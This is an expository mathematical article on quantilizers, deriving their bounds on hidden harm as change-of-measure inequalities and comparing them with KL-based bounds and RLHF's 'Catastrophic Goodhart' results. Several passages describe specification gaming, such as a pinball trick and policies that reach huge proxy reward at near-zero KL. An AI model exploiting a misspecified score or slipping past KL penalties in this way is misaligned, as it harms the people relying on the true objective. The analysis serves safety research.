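# Quantilizer cost guarantees as change-of-measure inequalities

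## The setting: a trusted base distribution, a new policy and an unknown cost

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, ranks the actions by a stated score, and picks at random from the top fraction q of them, whereas an ordinary optimizer takes the single best. On average, the harm that the score leaves out is at most 1/q times what the trusted distribution causes, whatever the harm consists of, as long as it is never negative. This guarantee belongs to a family of results that information theorists and statisticians call change-of-measure inequalities. Others in the family cover policies that the quantilizer's guarantee handles badly, but they require more knowledge about the harm.

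Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* lists her two founding posts, dated 28 September 2015 and 9 January 2016. Her paper *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* was part of AAAI's 2016 workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, uses the motivating example of a program that is given the task of making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The announcement also acknowledges that much depends on how one specifies the trusted distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

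### Five plans and a harm outside the score

The owner of a small shop asks an assistant for a plan to raise revenue next quarter. The assistant has a good model of what shop managers ordinarily propose when asked this. This model is the base distribution P, which is trusted and from which any new behaviour departs. The assistant can also estimate how much revenue each plan would bring in. This estimate is the utility U, the stated score it uses to rank the plans.

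U measures only money, but a plan may also cheat customers or wear out the staff. The cost c(a) is the harm of this kind that plan a does, averaged over the ways the plan might turn out. Nobody has written c down, and the owner could not do so if asked. But the owner has experience of the base distribution P, because shops have followed ordinary advice for years, and the damage has been bearable on average. The owner can therefore roughly estimate E_P[c], the expected cost when plans come from P, without knowing which plans are harmful.

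The policy Q is the distribution over plans that the assistant uses, and the goal is to bound E_Q[c]. The density ratio w(a) = Q(a)/P(a) is how many times as likely plan a is under Q as under P. A q-quantilizer samples from P restricted to the top fraction q of plans by utility. The table shows an example with five plans and q = 0.4, with money and harm in thousands of dollars. The last column is only for checking the arithmetic; neither the owner nor the assistant can see it.

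| Plan | P | U | Q (q = 0.4) | w | c (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions that are hard to cancel | 0.05 | 10 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Product bundles | 0.15 | 7 | 0.375 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Later closing time | 0.30 | 5 | 0.500 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Discount week | 0.30 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New paint on the shop front | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We compute the Q column by going down the list from the highest utility and adding up base probability until the total reaches 0.4. Subscriptions and bundles together contribute 0.20. Later closing has a base probability of 0.30, but only 0.20 of it is needed to reach 0.4, so we leave out the other 0.10. Dividing the included probabilities by 0.4 makes them sum to one. The ratio of Q to base probability is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the two plans included in full and 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, for later closing.

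Expected revenue rises from 4.15 under the base to 6.375 under the quantilizer. A maximizer would earn 10 by choosing the subscriptions every time, at a hidden cost of 20. The quantilizer is the same as the base at q = 1, moves toward the maximizer as q falls, and is the same as the maximizer when q is 0.05 or less.

In practice, one could draw many plans from a model of human proposals, score them and pick at random among the best. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn (2022) calls sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer. The topic page on LessWrong, however, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

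### The identity behind every bound

The expected cost of the policy is a sum over actions of Q(a)c(a). Multiply and divide each term by P(a):

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) = Σ P(a) · (Q(a)/P(a)) · c(a) = E_P[w c].

The equation expresses an average under a policy that may never have run as an average under the base, with which we have experience. For the shop, the subscriptions contribute 0.05 × 2.5 × 20 = 2.5 and later closing contributes 0.30 × 1.67 × 2 = 1.0, so E_P[w c] = 3.5, the same figure that the Q column gives directly. The base has an expected cost of 1.9.

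Because probabilities sum to one, w always averages to 1 under P, so E_Q[c] − E_P[c], here 1.6, is the covariance of w and c under P. A policy does extra harm only to the extent that it shifts probability towards harmful plans. The shop's policy does this because the most lucrative plan makes its money by cheating people.

Computing this covariance requires knowing c. A bound must therefore rely on partial knowledge of each factor, combining a limit on w with a matching limit on c to control their product even if both are large on the same plans. Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, describe a change-of-measure inequality in these terms, as an upper bound on an expectation under one distribution, built from a divergence between the two distributions and moments under the other. Their main application is machine learning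 theory, where P is a distribution over predictors, fixed before the data arrive, Q is the distribution after training, and the bound must hold for every Q at once.

The less a bound restricts the policy, the more it has to restrict the cost, as the catalogue in Ohnishi and Honorio illustrates. Their KL bound needs the base average of the exponential of the cost c. A chi-squared bound, which limits the average of w², needs only the base average of c². If w has a ceiling, as it does for a quantilizer, the base average of c is enough.

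All of this assumes that P(a) is positive wherever Q(a) is. Suppose the assistant invents a sixth plan, selling the customers' data, which no manager ever proposes, and chooses it one time in a hundred. If the plan costs M, the policy's expected cost includes the term 0.01 × M, but the base average is 1.9 whatever M is, because the base never takes the plan. No amount of experience with P can therefore limit that term. Only an upper limit on M from some other source could. A quantilizer avoids this problem because every action it takes has positive probability under P.

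A formula that averages over the base's actions can miss actions that the policy takes and the base never does. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives a two-outcome example. In the present notation, a policy takes each of two actions with probability 1/2, and the base always takes the first. The divergences of order above 1, defined below, are infinite, but the average of w^α over the base's actions is (1/2)^α, which is finite because it leaves out the second action.

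### Three measures of distance, and why they agree for a quantilizer

Limits on w usually come packaged as a divergence, a single number for how far Q has moved from P. Three matter here, all with natural logarithms and hence in units called nats:

- KL divergence: KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log w].
- Rényi divergence of order α, for positive α other than 1: D_α(Q‖P) = log E_P[w^α] / (α − 1).
- Max-divergence: D_∞(Q‖P) = log of the largest value of w.

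The Rényi divergence tends to the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and to the max-divergence as α goes to infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës show that it never decreases as α rises, and that at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence E_P[(w − 1)²]. They swap the letters used here, so Q is their reference distribution, and they call the divergence of infinite order the worst-case regret. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), for example, uses the name "max-divergence".

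Substituting w^(α−1) for c in the identity gives E_P[w^α] = E_Q[w^(α−1)], which makes these definitions easier to remember. Each divergence is the logarithm of some average of w over the actions that the policy takes. This is the geometric mean for KL, the arithmetic mean for order 2 and the maximum for the max-divergence. For the shop's quantilizer, w is 2.5 half the time and 1.67 the other half. The geometric mean is 2.04, the arithmetic mean 2.08 and the maximum 2.5, so the three divergences are 0.714, 0.734 and 0.916.

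The three numbers differ only because one plan straddles the threshold. Take q = 0.2 instead, so that subscriptions and bundles fit exactly. Now w is 5 on both plans and 0 on the rest, and every kind of average of a constant is that constant. In general, for a quantilizer without ties at the threshold, w is 1/q on a set of base probability q and 0 elsewhere, so

E_P[w^α] = q · (1/q)^α = (1/q)^(α−1),

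and taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves log(1/q), whatever α is. KL comes to the same value, since log w equals log(1/q) on every action that the policy can take. van Erven and Harremoës have this as their first example, for any distribution conditioned on an event.

A straddling plan can only lower the divergences. Suppose that each time the base proposes later closing, a coin tags the proposal as inside the top fraction with probability two thirds. Over tagged plans, the quantilizer is exactly the base conditioned on being inside, so the divergence of every order equals log 2.5. Dropping the tag cannot raise any of these divergences, by the data-processing inequality, so log(1/q) is an upper bound at every order. When the base spreads over thousands of plans, each of them improbable, the correction for the one straddling plan is negligible.

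Other policies behave differently. For example, if the assistant samples from the base distribution nine times in ten and otherwise takes the highest-scoring plan, w is 2.9 for the subscriptions and 0.9 for everything else.

| Policy | KL | Order 2 | Max-divergence | E_Q[c] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.734 | 0.916 | 3.50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 5.00 |
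| Base nine times in ten, otherwise the best plan | 0.064 | 0.174 | 1.065 | 3.71 |

The mixed policy is about eleven times closer to the base than the 0.4-quantilizer is by KL, but it is further away by max-divergence and does slightly more harm. The distance reported for such a policy therefore depends on the measure chosen. For a quantilizer, the choice doesn't matter, because its Rényi divergence from the base is log(1/q) at every order. If two bounds give different limits on a quantilizer's expected cost, the difference comes entirely from what each bound assumes about the cost.

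### Two costs to test the bounds on

Five plans are too few to show the effect of those assumptions, so from here on P will cover a very large number of plans, infinitely many where necessary. Two costs will recur.

The first is a catastrophe. Let c be 1 for plans that lead to it and 0 for all others, and suppose the base chooses such a plan with probability one in a million. Then E_P[c] is also one in a million, and a 0.01-quantilizer can raise it to at most one in ten thousand. Every moment E_P[c^p] with p > 0 is one in a million too, because c^p = c when c is 0 or 1. The cost is light-tailed under P, meaning that E_P[exp(λc)] is finite for some positive λ, and in this case it is finite for every positive λ. The harm is terrible but bounded, and only its frequency is in question.

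The second cost is unbounded. Let P(c > t) = t^(−1.5) for every t ≥ 1. Then c is always at least 1, and its mean E_P[c] is 1 plus the integral of t^(−1.5) from 1 to infinity, which is 1 + 2 = 3. The moment E_P[c^p] equals 1.5/(1.5 − p) for positive p < 1.5 and is infinite for p ≥ 1.5, so E_P[c²] is infinite. The cost is also heavy-tailed, meaning that E_P[exp(λc)] is infinite for every λ > 0.

Here, one plan in a thousand costs more than 100, and one in a million costs more than 10,000. Plans that cost more than 100 account for a tenth of the mean cost, yet about nine in ten records of a hundred plans drawn from the base distribution contain none of them.

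## Deriving the quantilizer's bound and testing whether it is tight

The quantilizer's guarantee holds because its density ratio w never exceeds 1/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this even for a plan that straddles the threshold. The quantilizer keeps at most the plan's whole probability P(a) and divides what it keeps by q, so Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

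The bound then takes two lines. For any cost that is never negative,

w(a) c(a) ≤ c(a)/q for every action a, and therefore

E_Q[c] = E_P[w c] ≤ E_P[c]/q.

For the shop at q = 0.4, the bound is 1.9/0.4 = 4.75, and the actual expected cost is 3.5. According to MIRI's announcement, which covers two common settings, the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of relying on the base, and the expected cost of relying on a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of the base.

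Taking logarithms, for a base cost above zero, separates what depends on the cost from what depends on the policy:

log E_Q[c] ≤ log E_P[c] + D_∞(Q‖P).

In the shop, the left side is 1.253 and the right side is 0.642 + 0.916 = 1.558.

The cost has to be non-negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Suppose the discount week earned goodwill worth 5.33 instead of costing 1, so its c is −5.33. The base's average cost would then be zero, because the goodwill would offset the harm from the other plans, and the ceiling, zero divided by q, would also be zero. But the quantilizer's average cost would still be 3.5, because it never picks the discount week.

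The proof does not use the utility U. A policy that kept the first 40 percent of plans in alphabetical order would have the same cap on w and so the same guarantee. This is why, as a commenter on the post *explained simply quantilizers* remarks, the factor holds no matter how badly someone has specified the goal. Another commenter suggests drawing N plans from the base and taking the best, as a simpler method that is almost as good as a quantilizer. The chosen plan's cost is at most the total cost of all N plans, which averages N times E_P[c]. Taking the best of ten therefore has the same guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer. However, no other policy with the same cap has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

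### The converse and the exact worst case

The proof shows that a cap on w is enough. It is also necessary. Suppose that a policy Q satisfies E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q for every non-negative cost. Pick any action a* that the base sometimes takes, and consider the cost that equals 1/P(a*) on a* and zero everywhere else. Then

E_P[c] = P(a*) · 1/P(a*) = 1, and E_Q[c] = Q(a*) · 1/P(a*) = w(a*).

The assumed guarantee becomes w(a*) ≤ 1/q. Since a* was arbitrary, the cap holds wherever the base has positive probability. Elsewhere the policy must have probability zero, as the example of selling the customers' data shows. Carey proves a version of this result in terms of rewards and credits it to Taylor's 2016 paper.

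The argument also applies to the policy that follows the base nine times in ten and otherwise takes the highest-scoring plan. This policy is 2.9 times as likely as the base to choose the subscriptions. If the subscriptions cost 20 and every other plan cost nothing, the expected cost would be 1 under the base and 2.9 under this policy. The 0.4-quantilizer's bound of 2.5 times the base's expected cost therefore doesn't hold for this policy, even though it is much closer to the base in KL divergence than the quantilizer is.

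Scaling the single-action cost by k turns the two halves of the argument into an exact statement. Among all non-negative costs whose base average is at most k, the highest expected cost the policy can incur is

sup E_Q[c] = k · max w = k · exp(D_∞(Q‖P)).

With infinitely many actions, w may have no largest value, or may take an extreme value only on a set with base probability zero. Van Erven and Harremoës therefore define the max-divergence with the essential supremum, the smallest number that w exceeds with base probability zero. The formula still holds, but the cost is now spread over a small set of actions where w is close to that number, and there may be no single cost that attains the supremum.

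So if we know only the mean of the cost, the max-divergence is the right measure of distance, and no bound that uses only the mean can improve on the one it gives. A policy can be close to the base in another divergence and still make a catastrophe much more likely. For example, suppose a policy causes the earlier catastrophe once in a thousand decisions, instead of the base's once in a million, and otherwise follows the base. Its KL divergence from the base is about 0.006, less than a hundredth of the 0.714 for the shop's 0.4-quantilizer, yet it makes the catastrophe 1,000 times as likely. More generally, raising the probability of an event from 1/n² to 1/n gives a KL divergence below (log n)/n, which vanishes as n grows, while the largest probability ratio, n, goes to infinity.

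Policies that always take a single action do badly by this standard. The shop's maximizer has w = 1/0.05 = 20, so its ceiling is 38 when the base averages 1.9. If the actions form a continuum in which no single action has positive base probability, there is no ceiling. Carey points out that this also applies to algorithms that choose the one action with the best weighted sum of score and closeness to the demonstrations. The closeness term is supposed to keep the choice near the base, but an action can look ordinary and still have base probability zero.

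*Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* (Rockafellar, 2018) describes the same restriction in mathematical finance. If a loss need only have a finite mean, the alternative probability distributions used to evaluate it must have bounded density ratios, a condition Rockafellar calls severe. He instead requires losses and density ratios to have finite second moments, which allows fewer losses but more distributions.

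The worst case for a quantilizer is when all the cost falls on plans that it keeps in full. At q = 0.2, the shop's quantilizer keeps the subscriptions and the bundles. If each of these cost 9.5 and the other three plans cost nothing, the base would still average 0.2 × 9.5 = 1.9, but the quantilizer would incur 9.5 every time, exactly five times as much. However the base's average cost of 1.9 is divided between the two plans, the quantilizer averages 9.5. For example, if the subscriptions cost 38 and every other plan cost nothing, the quantilizer would average 0.25 × 38 = 9.5.

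This worst case requires the harm to be concentrated in the highest-scoring plans. If harm were unrelated to score, the quantilizer would do no more expected harm than the base distribution. Carey uses a pinball game in which harm and high scores can coincide. A player can score well by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there, which counts as harm if the designer dislikes the trick.

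### A sharper bound from the distribution of costs

The worst case above fixes the policy and varies the cost. If the cost's distribution under the base is known, we can instead fix that distribution and find the policy with w ≤ 1/q that does the most harm.

List the plans from the costliest downwards, add up base probability until the total reaches q, and split the last plan if necessary. The average cost over this portion is the mean of the worst fraction q. In finance it is called the conditional value at risk, abbreviated CVaR. Rockafellar also uses the name "superquantile", which is meant for applications outside finance. Both names usually come with a level α, which corresponds to 1 − q here. The sharper bound is

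E_Q[c] ≤ CVaR_q(c) ≤ E_P[c]/q.

The first inequality holds because w lies between 0 and 1/q and averages 1 under P. Under those limits, E_P[w c] is largest when a policy puts the full ratio 1/q on the highest-cost plans until it has used up its probability, and that maximum is the worst-fraction mean. Rockafellar gives this as an example of duality, in which the superquantile is the largest expected loss over all distributions whose density ratio is at most 1/(1 − α). The second inequality holds because the worst fraction contributes q times its mean to E_P[c], and the remaining plans contribute at least zero.

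In the shop at q = 0.4, the worst fraction consists of the subscriptions, later closing and 0.05 of the probability on the discount week. Its mean harm is (0.05 × 20 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.05 × 1)/0.4 = 4.125, between the true 3.5 and the simple bound of 4.75. A quantilizer would have a mean harm of 4.125 if its score ranked the plans from most to least harmful.

There is also a derivation that uses only the simple bound. For any threshold C, the cost is at most C plus whatever exceeds C. The excess is never negative, so the simple bound applies to it:

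E_Q[c] ≤ C + E_P[max(0, c − C)]/q.

Setting C = 0 gives back E_P[c]/q. By Rockafellar's formula, the smallest value of the right-hand side over all C is the conditional value at risk, reached when C is the cost at the edge of the worst fraction. The derivation does not require c to be non-negative. In the version of the shop where the discount week earns goodwill, the true value is 3.5. Dividing the mean by q gave a false upper bound of zero, while the worst-fraction mean gives a valid one of 4.0.

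The improvement can be large for the heavy-tailed cost, which has a Pareto distribution. With q = 0.01, the worst hundredth begins where P(c > t) = t^(−1.5) = 0.01, at t = 100^(2/3), or about 21.5. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) uses the fact that a Pareto distribution conditioned on exceeding a threshold keeps its shape and changes only its minimum. The mean is three times the minimum for this shape, so the worst-fraction mean is 3 × 21.5, or about 65, compared with the simple bound of 3/0.01 = 300.

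The simple bound is so much higher because it allows for all the expected harm to lie in the fraction the quantilizer keeps. For this cost, the worst hundredth of plans accounts for only about 22 percent of the expected harm.

How much the sharper form improves the bound depends on the shape of the cost distribution. The table compares three costs with a base mean of 3: a rare disaster that costs 3,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise, the heavy-tailed cost, and a light-tailed exponential cost with P(c > t) = exp(−t/3). The figures for the last two follow from the formulas in Norton and colleagues.

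| q | Bound from the mean alone | Worst-fraction mean: rare disaster | Worst-fraction mean: heavy-tailed | Worst-fraction mean: exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 30 | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 300 | 64.6 | 16.8 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 23.7 |

For the rare disaster, the sharper form gives the same bound as the simple one at these values of q, because every harmful plan falls within the worst fraction. The same is true of the one-in-a-million catastrophe at q = 0.01. The two bounds differ only when q is below the probability of the disaster. At q = 0.0001 the simple bound for the rare disaster is 30,000, ten times the most any plan can cost, while the worst-fraction mean stays at 3,000. As q shrinks, the worst-fraction mean grows as q^(−2/3) for the heavy-tailed cost and only as 1 + log(1/q) for the exponential cost.

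All three costs have the same mean, so an owner who knows only the mean cannot tell which column applies and has to use the simple bound. To calculate the worst-fraction mean, the owner must know how costs are distributed in the upper tail. To compare several values of q, up to q = 1, the owner needs the whole distribution. The owner still does not need to know which plans are harmful.

Past experience is a poor guide to that tail, because a record of 100 ordinary plans contains on average only one from the worst 1%. The threshold formula helps somewhat, because it holds for any C, so we don't need to know exactly where the worst fraction begins. For the heavy-tailed cost, the average excess over C is 2/√C when C is at least 1. At q = 0.01, a threshold of 10 therefore gives a bound of 73 and a threshold of 50 gives 78, compared with the optimum of 65. But the formula still requires the average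 excess, which depends on the same rare plans.

### Limits of the guarantee

Both bounds are relative to the base. If ordinary advice did 50,000 dollars of hidden harm on average, the ceiling for a 0.1-quantilizer would be 500,000 dollars, which may be more than the shop is worth. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* calls for a base from which one can sample many times without ever getting a bad output. The arithmetic supports such a standard. To guarantee that a 0.01-quantilizer causes a catastrophe at most once in a million decisions, an owner needs a base that causes one at most once in a hundred million, and no shop has a long enough record to check that.

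A base distribution can also be harmful but seem tolerable overall if ordinary plans do great harm and roughly as much good. A quantilizer could then keep most of the harm, or multiply it, and lose the good that offset it. According to MIRI's announcement, Taylor shows that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

The bound also applies only to the average cost over the policy's random choice in a single decision. Over many decisions, the factors can multiply. Even in one decision, the actual cost may be far above the average. Applying the simple bound to a cost that is 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise gives Q(A) ≤ P(A)/q for any event A. For the heavy-tailed cost at q = 0.01, this allows a one-in-ten chance of a cost above 100, although the expected cost is at most 65. A policy that draws from exactly the worst hundredth of plans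 reaches both limits and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a cost above 460.

A ceiling on hidden harm also doesn't mean that the quantilizer does better than the base overall. Carey states that if the base's hidden cost averages at most k, the quantilizer's true performance, the score minus the hidden cost, is at least E_Q[U] − k/q. For the shop at q = 0.4, this lower bound is 6.375 − 4.75 = 1.625, which is less than the 4.15 − 1.9 = 2.25 that the base achieves. The quantilizer achieves 2.875, but the owner can't know this without knowing c.

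Carey's experiments similarly show that the guarantee need not bring a gain in practice. He trained quantilizers on human play in three simulated tasks where the stated score differed from the true one, and compared them with plain imitation and with reinforcement learning on the stated score. In all three tasks, the reinforcement learners did well on the stated score but badly on the true one, where the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizers had mixed results against imitation. A 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better in a task where a simulated robot hops forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in a car-driving task and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition on the hidden cost.

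Carey names two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The quantilizers learned from a sample of human play rather than the base distribution itself, and the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer's distribution. Either error can make w exceed 1/q for some behaviour, which raises the factor in the bound on expected cost from 1/q to the largest value of w.

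## Deriving the KL bound and the condition it puts on rare large costs

The max-divergence bound is of little use for a policy that stays close to its base almost everywhere but makes a few actions thousands of times more likely. Large ratios on rare actions hardly change the KL divergence, so a bound in terms of KL covers many of these policies. However, it also requires the cost to be light-tailed under P, which means that very large costs are exponentially rare.

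### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

For any positive λ,

E_Q[c] ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(λc)]) / λ.

This inequality comes from the Donsker–Varadhan representation of KL divergence, which, according to Ohnishi and Honorio, underlies most PAC-Bayesian bounds, the bounds on randomly chosen predictors mentioned earlier. If the policy takes an action that the base never takes, KL is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise the proof is one line:

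E_P[exp(λc)] ≥ E_Q[exp(λc)/w] = E_Q[exp(λc − log w)] ≥ exp(λE_Q[c] − KL(Q‖P)).

The first step drops the actions that the policy never takes, which can only lower the average because exponentials are positive. Dividing by w turns what remains into an average under Q. The last step uses Jensen's inequality, since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the bound.

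A second proof also shows how much the bound overshoots. Suppose the exponential moment E_P[exp(λc)] is finite, and let P_λ be the distribution that multiplies each P(a) by exp(λc(a)) and rescales the result to sum to one. Writing out the KL divergence of Q from P_λ gives

KL(Q‖P_λ) = KL(Q‖P) − λE_Q[c] + log E_P[exp(λc)].

The left side is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality again. The bound exceeds the expected cost by KL(Q‖P_λ)/λ, so equality holds only when Q is P_λ, a policy that weights actions exponentially by the harm they do.

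Neither proof requires the cost to be non-negative, so the KL bound also holds in the version of the shop example where the discount week earns goodwill, which counts as a negative cost.

### What λ does

The bound is the sum of KL(Q‖P)/λ, which falls as λ grows, and log E_P[exp(λc)]/λ, which Grünwald, Pérez-Ortiz and Mhammedi (2023), in *Exponential Stochastic Inequality*, call the annealed expectation. The second term is close to the ordinary mean E_P[c] when λ is near zero, and rises towards the largest cost possible under the base distribution P as λ grows. A small λ therefore makes the divergence term large, while a large λ gives too much weight to the worst plans.

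For the shop's 0.4-quantilizer, whose KL divergence is 0.714, the terms are:

| λ | KL/λ | Annealed expectation | Bound on E_Q[c] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 16.8 |
| 0.146 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 14.0 | 15.4 |

The best λ is about 0.146, which gives a bound of 9.7. This is much worse than the max-divergence bound of 4.75, even though calculating it requires the whole distribution of costs and the max-divergence bound requires only the mean. The KL bound must hold for every policy with a KL of 0.714, including one that chooses the subscriptions 46 percent of the time and has an expected cost of 9.7. The quantilizer's cap on w limits the subscriptions to 12.5 percent, but the KL bound doesn't use that cap.

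The inequality holds for all positive λ at once, so an owner who knows P, Q and the cost distribution can pick the λ that gives the tightest bound. When the bound is computed from a sample and holds only with high probability for each λ, someone who picks λ after seeing the sample must allow for the chance that the bound fails for any of the candidate values. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* that two earlier papers left out this correction.

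### Sub-Gaussian and bounded costs

Few owners know E_P[exp(λc)] for every λ. A common substitute is a parameter that limits it. A cost is sub-Gaussian under P with parameter σ if

log E_P[exp(λ(c − E_P[c]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every real λ.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, so a sub-Gaussian cost has tails no heavier than those of some normal distribution. The bound uses only positive λ, so only the condition on unusually large costs matters here. Substituting it into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

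E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] + λσ²/2 + KL(Q‖P)/λ.

The last two terms are smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, and then

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] + σ√(2 KL(Q‖P)).

The max-divergence bound multiplies the base's mean cost, while the KL bound adds a term to it. That term is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so it rises fastest, per unit of KL, for the first small departures from the base, and quadrupling the KL only doubles it.

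The same formula, with reward in place of c, limits how much reward a policy can gain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. In earlier experiments, the reward of trained language models had grown roughly with the square root of KL.

A cost between 0 and B is sub-Gaussian with σ = B/2, whatever its distribution. To see why, consider log E_P[exp(λc)] as a function of λ. Its slope at zero is E_P[c], and its second derivative at λ is the variance of c under the tilted distribution P_λ. No variable confined to an interval of length B has a variance above B²/4, which it reaches by taking each endpoint half the time. Integrating twice gives log E_P[exp(λc)] ≤ λE_P[c] + λ²B²/8, which is the sub-Gaussian condition with σ = B/2. The bound becomes

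E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] + B√(KL(Q‖P)/2).

No plan in the shop costs more than 20, so this gives 1.9 + 20 × √0.357, or about 13.8. This is higher than 9.7 because it uses only the mean and the ceiling.

PAC-Bayesian bounds contain the same square root. A predictor's average loss over n independent examples, with each loss between 0 and 1, is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/(2√n), so σ√(2 KL) becomes √(KL/(2n)). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues start from the classic bound for bounded losses, which has this form with an extra logarithmic term inside the root because the bound holds with high probability for a random sample.

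The KL bound works for any cost whose exponential moment is finite at some positive λ, even if the cost is not sub-Gaussian. For the exponential cost from the previous section, with P(c > t) = exp(−t/3), the moment is 1/(1 − 3λ) when λ is below 1/3 and infinite when λ is larger. For a 0.01-quantilizer, whose KL is log 100, or about 4.6, the best λ is 0.29, which gives a bound of 22.9. The bound from the mean alone is 300, and the mean cost of the worst hundredth of plans is 16.8.

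### A KL limit without an exponential moment

For the heavy-tailed cost, with P(c > t) = t^(−1.5), the right side of the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is infinite for every policy. No other proof can give a finite bound in terms of KL, because policies extremely close to the base in KL can have arbitrarily large expected cost.

The base incurs a cost above one million with probability one in a billion. Take a policy that does so with probability 0.001, keeps the relative probabilities of plans unchanged within each of the two groups, and otherwise follows the base. The KL divergence has one term for each group:

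0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 × log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 = 0.0128.

Plans that cost more than a million cost three million on average, so the policy's mean cost is about 0.001 × 3,000,000 + 3, or 3,003, while the base's is 3. The KL divergence is 0.0128, which looks negligible despite this increase. The largest density ratio is one million, so the max-divergence bound still holds and caps the policy's mean cost at three million.

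The KL can be smaller still for the same damage. In the table, the policy exceeds a threshold t with probability 1,000/t.

| Threshold t | Probability under the policy | KL | Largest density ratio | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 10⁻³ | 0.013 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 3,003 |
| One billion | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000016 | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 3,003 |
| One trillion | 10⁻⁹ | 0.00000002 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 3,003 |

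Suppose a policy places a small probability δ on costs above t. This adds at least about δt to the expected cost and uses at most about δ log(1/P(c > t)) of KL, so the KL per unit of added cost is at most about log(1/P(c > t))/t. For the heavy-tailed cost, this ratio is 1.5 log(t)/t, which goes to zero as t grows, so a policy can add the same expected cost with less and less KL by placing smaller probabilities on larger costs. For the exponential cost, the ratio is 1/3 at every threshold. Placing probability 0.001 on exponential costs above a million would take about 333 nats.

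A cost can cause this failure even when all its moments are finite, so finite moments are not enough for a guarantee based on KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with draws from a Weibull distribution, P(X ≥ x) = exp(−x^θ) with θ between 0 and 1. Given n draws, a selector picks the largest with probability proportional to 1/log n, and otherwise picks one at random. The mutual information between the draws and the choice is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the distribution they would have if they were independent. It stays bounded as n grows, but the expected value of the chosen draw grows without limit, at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1).

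### Catastrophic Goodhart

Language-model training uses KL divergence for a similar purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to score well on a reward model learned from human judgements, and subtract a penalty proportional to the trained model's KL divergence from a base model. The penalty is meant to keep the trained model to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine when it can do this, writing the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If the shop's true performance V is its revenue U minus the hidden harm c, then the error X is c.

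In the notation used here (Kwa and colleagues call the base Q and the new policy P), their first four theorems are:

- Theorem 1. If a quantity is heavy-tailed under P, then for any M and any positive ε there is a distribution Q with a mean above M and KL(Q‖P) below ε.
- Theorem 2. If the quantity is light-tailed under P, a limit on KL limits its mean under Q, and the mean under Q approaches the mean under P as KL goes to zero.
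- Theorem 3. Theorem 1 carries over to policies that act in steps, provided that each action has a fixed result, the return depends only on the final state, and the return under the base policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. A language model fits this description if its reward depends only on the finished text. Some policy then has a mean return above M with an average KL per step below ε.
- Theorem 4. Suppose X and V are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. As the weight β on the KL penalty falls to zero, the mean of V under the optimal policy goes to infinity.

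The proof of Theorem 1 generalizes the construction above. It raises the probability of exceeding t to k/t for a constant k and lets t grow. Theorem 2 also follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. If λ shrinks to zero more slowly than KL does, then KL/λ and the difference between the annealed expectation and the mean both vanish. The proof of Theorem 3 reweights whole texts by a factor that depends only on their return, which makes the KL between texts equal to the KL between returns. It then derives the probability of each next token.

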